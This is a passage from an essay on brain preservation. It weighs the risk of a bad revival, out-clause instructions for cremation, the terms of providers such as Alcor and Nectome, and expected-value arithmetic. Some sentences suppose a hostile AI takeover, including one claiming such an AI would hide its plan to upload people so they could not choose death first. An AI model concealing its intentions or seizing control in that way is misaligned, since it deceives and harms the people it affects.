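The idea Error raised, that every mathematically possible world exists, is called the mathematical universe hypothesis, or MUH. If it is true, every moment of a person's life, including the last, has a continuation in some world. Permanent death would probably be impossible, which Error found frightening in itself. Turchin and Chernyakov similarly argue that in any sufficiently large universe, nobody can permanently destroy the information that makes up a person, just as nobody can destroy the number 137, because the same information may appear again elsewhere.

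Error was not sure what preservation would do in such a world. Error imagined that signing up has a 5% chance of working, and that humanity has a separate 1% chance of curing ageing before anyone Error cares about dies. Error asked whether signing up would shift their future away from worlds where everyone gets the cure and towards worlds where Error grows senile and wakes up alone.

Without preservation, and ignoring stranger ways of surviving, Error survives only in the 1% of futures with the cure. With preservation, Error also wakes up alone in 5% of the other 99%, or 4.95% of all futures. The cure then accounts for about 17% of the futures in which Error survives (1 part in 5.95), and waking up alone accounts for the other 83%. But the cure still occurs in 1% of all futures, so signing up only adds futures in which Error survives. It looks like a loss only to someone who is certain to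 find themselves in a future where they survive, which Error thought MUH might imply.

A reader of Critch's survey had a similar thought, that signing up might make a person more likely to experience an early death, because such a death could lead to so many revived copies. The reader was confused about how to reason in such cases and gave the idea little weight. That seems sensible, since nobody has a settled way to compare shares of an infinite collection of worlds.

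If MUH is true, cremation cannot give Error the permanent death they were counting on. It removes one way someone might revive them but leaves any others, good or bad. Roy's only answer to this was that preservation keeps open the option of dying later. That option is useful to a preserved person only if somebody else will carry out their wishes.

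## Can a preserved person's wishes limit the risk?

In a one-sentence reply about the mathematical universe hypothesis under *Cryonics is free*, Roy wrote that ending one's life before going into storage is not "qualitatively different" from ending it afterwards, but that waiting "maintains option value", at least as far as that hypothesis is concerned.

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, when more is known. Preservation keeps that option open because a stored brain can still be cremated later, while cremation can't be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preserved person has an even chance of a future worth +10 to them and one worth −10, where staying dead counts as 0. If they have to accept either future, the gamble is worth 0 on average. If somebody reliably ends their preservation whenever the bad future is coming, it is worth 5.

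That somebody can't be the preserved person, who relies on other people, as Roy said in their other remark. If those others act in only half of the bad futures, the 5 falls to 2.5, and if they never act, it falls to 0. Roy did not connect the two remarks. They are compatible, but together they mean that a person who chooses preservation leaves the option to someone else. Roy may also have been thinking of a person who ends their life after revival. The choice would then be that person's own, unless they woke in one of Story's traps.

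### Leaving instructions

In 2015, the LessWrong post *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* proposed an "out-clause". Before preservation, a person lists the circumstances in which they would want their storage to end. If those circumstances come about, the organisation that has their brain takes it out of storage. The post's examples were an unfriendly AI about to arrive, or a malevolent dictator's army about to take over the world.

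One commenter took this for a "do not resuscitate" order and objected that the worst revivers would ignore it. The writer explained that the organisation would act earlier, when it saw steps towards a terrible future or when such a future became more likely than the person would accept, so that a cruel reviver would find no brain to revive. The commenter agreed that this would help, but thought many bad futures would come too quickly.

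Other readers found practical problems. One thought the organisation might misread the instructions, and that vague ones might make corruption easier, but was still about 65% sure that instructions would do more good than harm. Another added that the organisation might understand the instructions and be willing to follow them but be unable to, because an AI took over too fast or a new law forbade it. If revival took thousands of years, perhaps nobody could read the language.

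Readers also argued about consent. One compared the out-clause to assisted suicide for someone who is neither terminally ill nor in pain, and who has only a vague idea of the future they are refusing. Another imagined a future in which there has been a nuclear war but everyone is telekinetic. Nobody writing instructions today would have considered whether the telekinesis makes up for the war. These are reasons to keep the triggers narrow, but living wills have a similar problem, since people write them without knowing what their illness will be like.

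A different commenter wrote, "Don't choose death, choose deferment." If the world is bad, a preserved person can stay in storage until it improves, and an instruction to destroy the brain gives up that chance. Asking to wait works well as long as whoever has the brain respects the request, but it leaves the brain intact for anyone who takes it by force. Cremation protects against everyone, including people who never read the instructions, but it also rules out every good revival.

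### What providers will agree to

*Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*, another LessWrong post, was written by someone who wanted a provider to promise to revive them only if they would have the right to die. They reported that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, a provider in Michigan, gave the usual reassurance that an apathetic world would not bother with revival. But after a childhood of well-meant restrictions that they had found unbearable, the writer feared a society that would insist on keeping them alive for their own good. The reassurance doesn't address that fear, because the providers expected a caring society to do the reviving.

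The author said both organisations had refused to accept conditions. An Alcor member replied that after signing up they had received a ten-page form, which asked whether uploading was acceptable and how many people should be revived first, and left space for other conditions. The author then quoted an Alcor representative, who clarified that most members submit a "Statement of Revival Preferences" but that Alcor cannot guarantee anyone will follow it. Another commenter knew people who wanted Alcor to thaw them if certain things happened, such as particular advances in AI, but remembered Alcor saying it couldn't do that.

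Alcor's standard contract is consistent with both answers. Its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, an undated form, commits Alcor to good-faith efforts to follow the choices a member records in an addendum, but gives it "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to follow them. Preserving someone does not commit Alcor to any special request they made unless an officer has accepted it in a signed document. Alcor may also pass a member's remains to another organisation with different policies, and does not guarantee that the other organisation will act in good faith.

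The same terms give Alcor more power than the member to end a preservation. Alcor may do so regardless of the member's stated preferences, as long as it is not guilty of wilful misconduct. A member can cancel only personally, by a registered letter with two witnesses, and not through a lawyer or other representative, so the right is of no use after death. Members can name contacts whom Alcor will try to notify if their preservation is in danger, but the contacts' role is to help keep it going. The contract also gives no rights to third parties, so a friend who knew the member's wishes would have little to enforce.

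Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* lists three reasons for storage to end: it becomes infeasible, the money runs out, or revival succeeds. It does not list a future that the member would hate. Alcor agrees to attempt revival once it judges in good faith that it can revive and rehabilitate the person satisfactorily and at a practical cost, and it warns that nobody knows what future law will allow. Most of this is ordinary caution from an organisation that may have to look after people for centuries. For Roy, who said in 2024 that they were signed up with Alcor, such a contract preserves the option only as far as Alcor chooses to honour it.

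Oregon Brain Preservation describes its goal as future revival "if this ever becomes feasible and humane". The word "humane" offers some reassurance, since it suggests that the organisation would not knowingly revive someone into misery. But this goal leaves open who would judge what is humane and whether the person's own view would count. A society that bans suicide might sincerely consider its revivals humane. The goal also doesn't commit anyone to destroying a brain if the outlook turns bad, and it wouldn't restrain an outsider who takes one.

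Nectome goes furthest in asking clients what they want. Harms visited the company in March 2026 and reported in *Nectome* (2026) that it plans to interview clients about whether they want to be early adopters of revival, whether they would accept uploading if biological revival were impossible, and which countries their remains must never enter. It also plans to ask whether they want to be cremated if war, tyranny or AI seems to be ruining the world. Harms, an AI alignment researcher who had bought two of Nectome's discount cards, thought it offered finer control than other organisations.

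Error, a reader of a post by Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, worried that strangers who disliked them might one day hold a copyable version of their mind. Song replied that "conditional cremation" reduces the risk to about what living people face at the time. That could be true in any given year if the cremation happens as quickly as a living person could act. But storage still adds years of exposure, so the reply only partly answers Error's worry.

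The promise was also untested, because Nectome had not yet preserved a human client at the time of the visit. After preservation, it intends to hand legal control to a separate non-profit, which would have to carry out any cremation but did not yet exist. Harms guessed that, leaving aside upheaval from AI, Nectome had a 40% chance of falling apart within fifty years. If the company and the money are both lost, Nectome plans to move clients who want preservation whatever happens into permafrost and cremate the rest. That default suits someone with Error's worry, provided there is time to carry it out.

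Chemical preservation makes this plan more important. A brain in liquid nitrogen thaws and decays if its keepers disappear, whereas fixed tissue can survive much longer without care. This helps people who want to be revived, but it also means a brain could outlast everyone who promised to destroy it.

### Three bad futures

Instructions are most likely to work when political decline is slow. If a country drifted into dictatorship over thirty years, the organisation's staff could follow the news, move the brains abroad, and cremate those whose owners asked for it before the regime took control. But somebody would still have to decide when conditions were bad enough to act, and dictatorships sometimes end. A sensible instruction might therefore have two stages, ruling out revival under such a regime and allowing cremation only if the regime is about to seize the brains.

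The law could block an out-clause even in a fairly decent country. Nectome's founder hopes that governments will one day treat preserved people like patients in a medically induced coma. That would protect them from neglect and from some of the abuses in Critch's survey. But cremating a patient in a coma is killing them, so stronger legal protection may make an out-clause harder to carry out.

In a sudden AI takeover, there may be no time to act. One Alcor member argued on LessWrong that an AI that wanted to upload people would be making a mistake to announce it, because some of them would choose to die first. A useful trigger has to come before the takeover, so it has to rely on a forecast, and forecasters disagree. When Harms asked Nectome's team about AI, including the risk of doom, their opinions were "all over the place". If the trigger were "a hostile AI is imminent", one staff member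 might want to cremate a client immediately while another saw no reason to.

People also change their minds about what to fear. In July 2023, the author who had asked for conditions decided to sign up without them. They now thought humans had almost no chance of controlling superintelligent AI, and considered this good news because an AI might become friendly on its own. They still put the chance of doom at about 90%. If they had been preserved a few years earlier, with an instruction to cremate them if humans lost control of AI, that instruction would have led to their destruction in a future they later came to hope for.

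In a later LessWrong essay, written for Nectome, Harms treats a plan as a starting point that helps people notice when things go wrong and adapt. This is good advice for living people, but someone in storage can't revise a plan, so they would need to name a person they trust to reinterpret their instructions, and probably a successor for that person. Harms also suggests that even an uncaring AI might keep preserved people to trade them to aliens, who might treat them well. A client who chose cremation at the first sign of a takeover would lose this remote possibility.

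A statement of preferences does nothing against a reviver who ignores all instructions. The only protection is to destroy the brain before anyone scans it, because cremating the original afterward would not delete any digital copies. One reader of the 2015 post imagined digital blueprints of preserved brains becoming free to download, after which children would run the copies to learn programming and search companies would make the copies read every page on the internet.

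One commenter on that post at first thought such cases too absurd to deserve a probability. They argued that an AI indifferent to human values would use our atoms for something else, that an economy of uploads would need the storage space, and that anyone who needed workers could make new minds content to do the work. Other readers called this a failure of imagination. They replied that a future society might build a real hell to punish people for perceived sins, such as eating meat, or that a partly friendly AI might care about humans in the wrong way. Someone also has to be the first person on whom revival is tested.

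The commenter, who had assumed that powerful AI would arrive through a rapid intelligence explosion, changed their mind after realising that if it grew out of human brain emulations instead, some of those minds might care about hurting people. They could not give a probability, thought it might be very low, and did not conclude that nobody should sign up. That is reasonable, because the stories show that such a motive is possible but not that it is common.

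### How much instructions could change the balance

The earlier example gave a good revival a 5% chance and a bad one 0.5%, so preservation was worthwhile as long as the harm of a bad revival was less than 10 times the value of a good one. Now suppose that instructions prevent half of the bad revivals and wrongly stop a tenth of the good ones. The chances become 4.5% and 0.25%, and the limit rises to

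4.5 ÷ 0.25 = 18.

Someone who thinks a bad revival would be 15 times as bad as a good one would be good should therefore accept preservation only with an out-clause. If they think it would be 20 times as bad, they should refuse either way. If they think it would be less than twice as bad, they are better off without the clause, because they would lose more from the good revivals it stops than they would gain from the bad ones it prevents.

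If instructions prevent a share *s* of bad revivals and a share *w* of good ones, the old limit is multiplied by (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *s*). The limit rises only if *s* is larger than *w*. A client who asks for cremation as soon as AI reaches some level of ability might avoid 90% of bad revivals but also lose 90% of good ones. The limit would then stay at 10, and the client would be much less likely to wake up.

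The figure of one half may be too generous. If sudden takeovers account for four fifths of the bad revivals and instructions prevent none of those, then preventing all the others still leaves a 0.4% chance of a bad revival. With a tenth of the good revivals still lost, the limit is 11.25, hardly better than before. The calculation also assumes that all bad revivals are equally bad. Instructions work best when decline is slow and revivers respect the person's wishes, so the remaining cases are likely to be worse than average, and even 11.25 looks optimistic.
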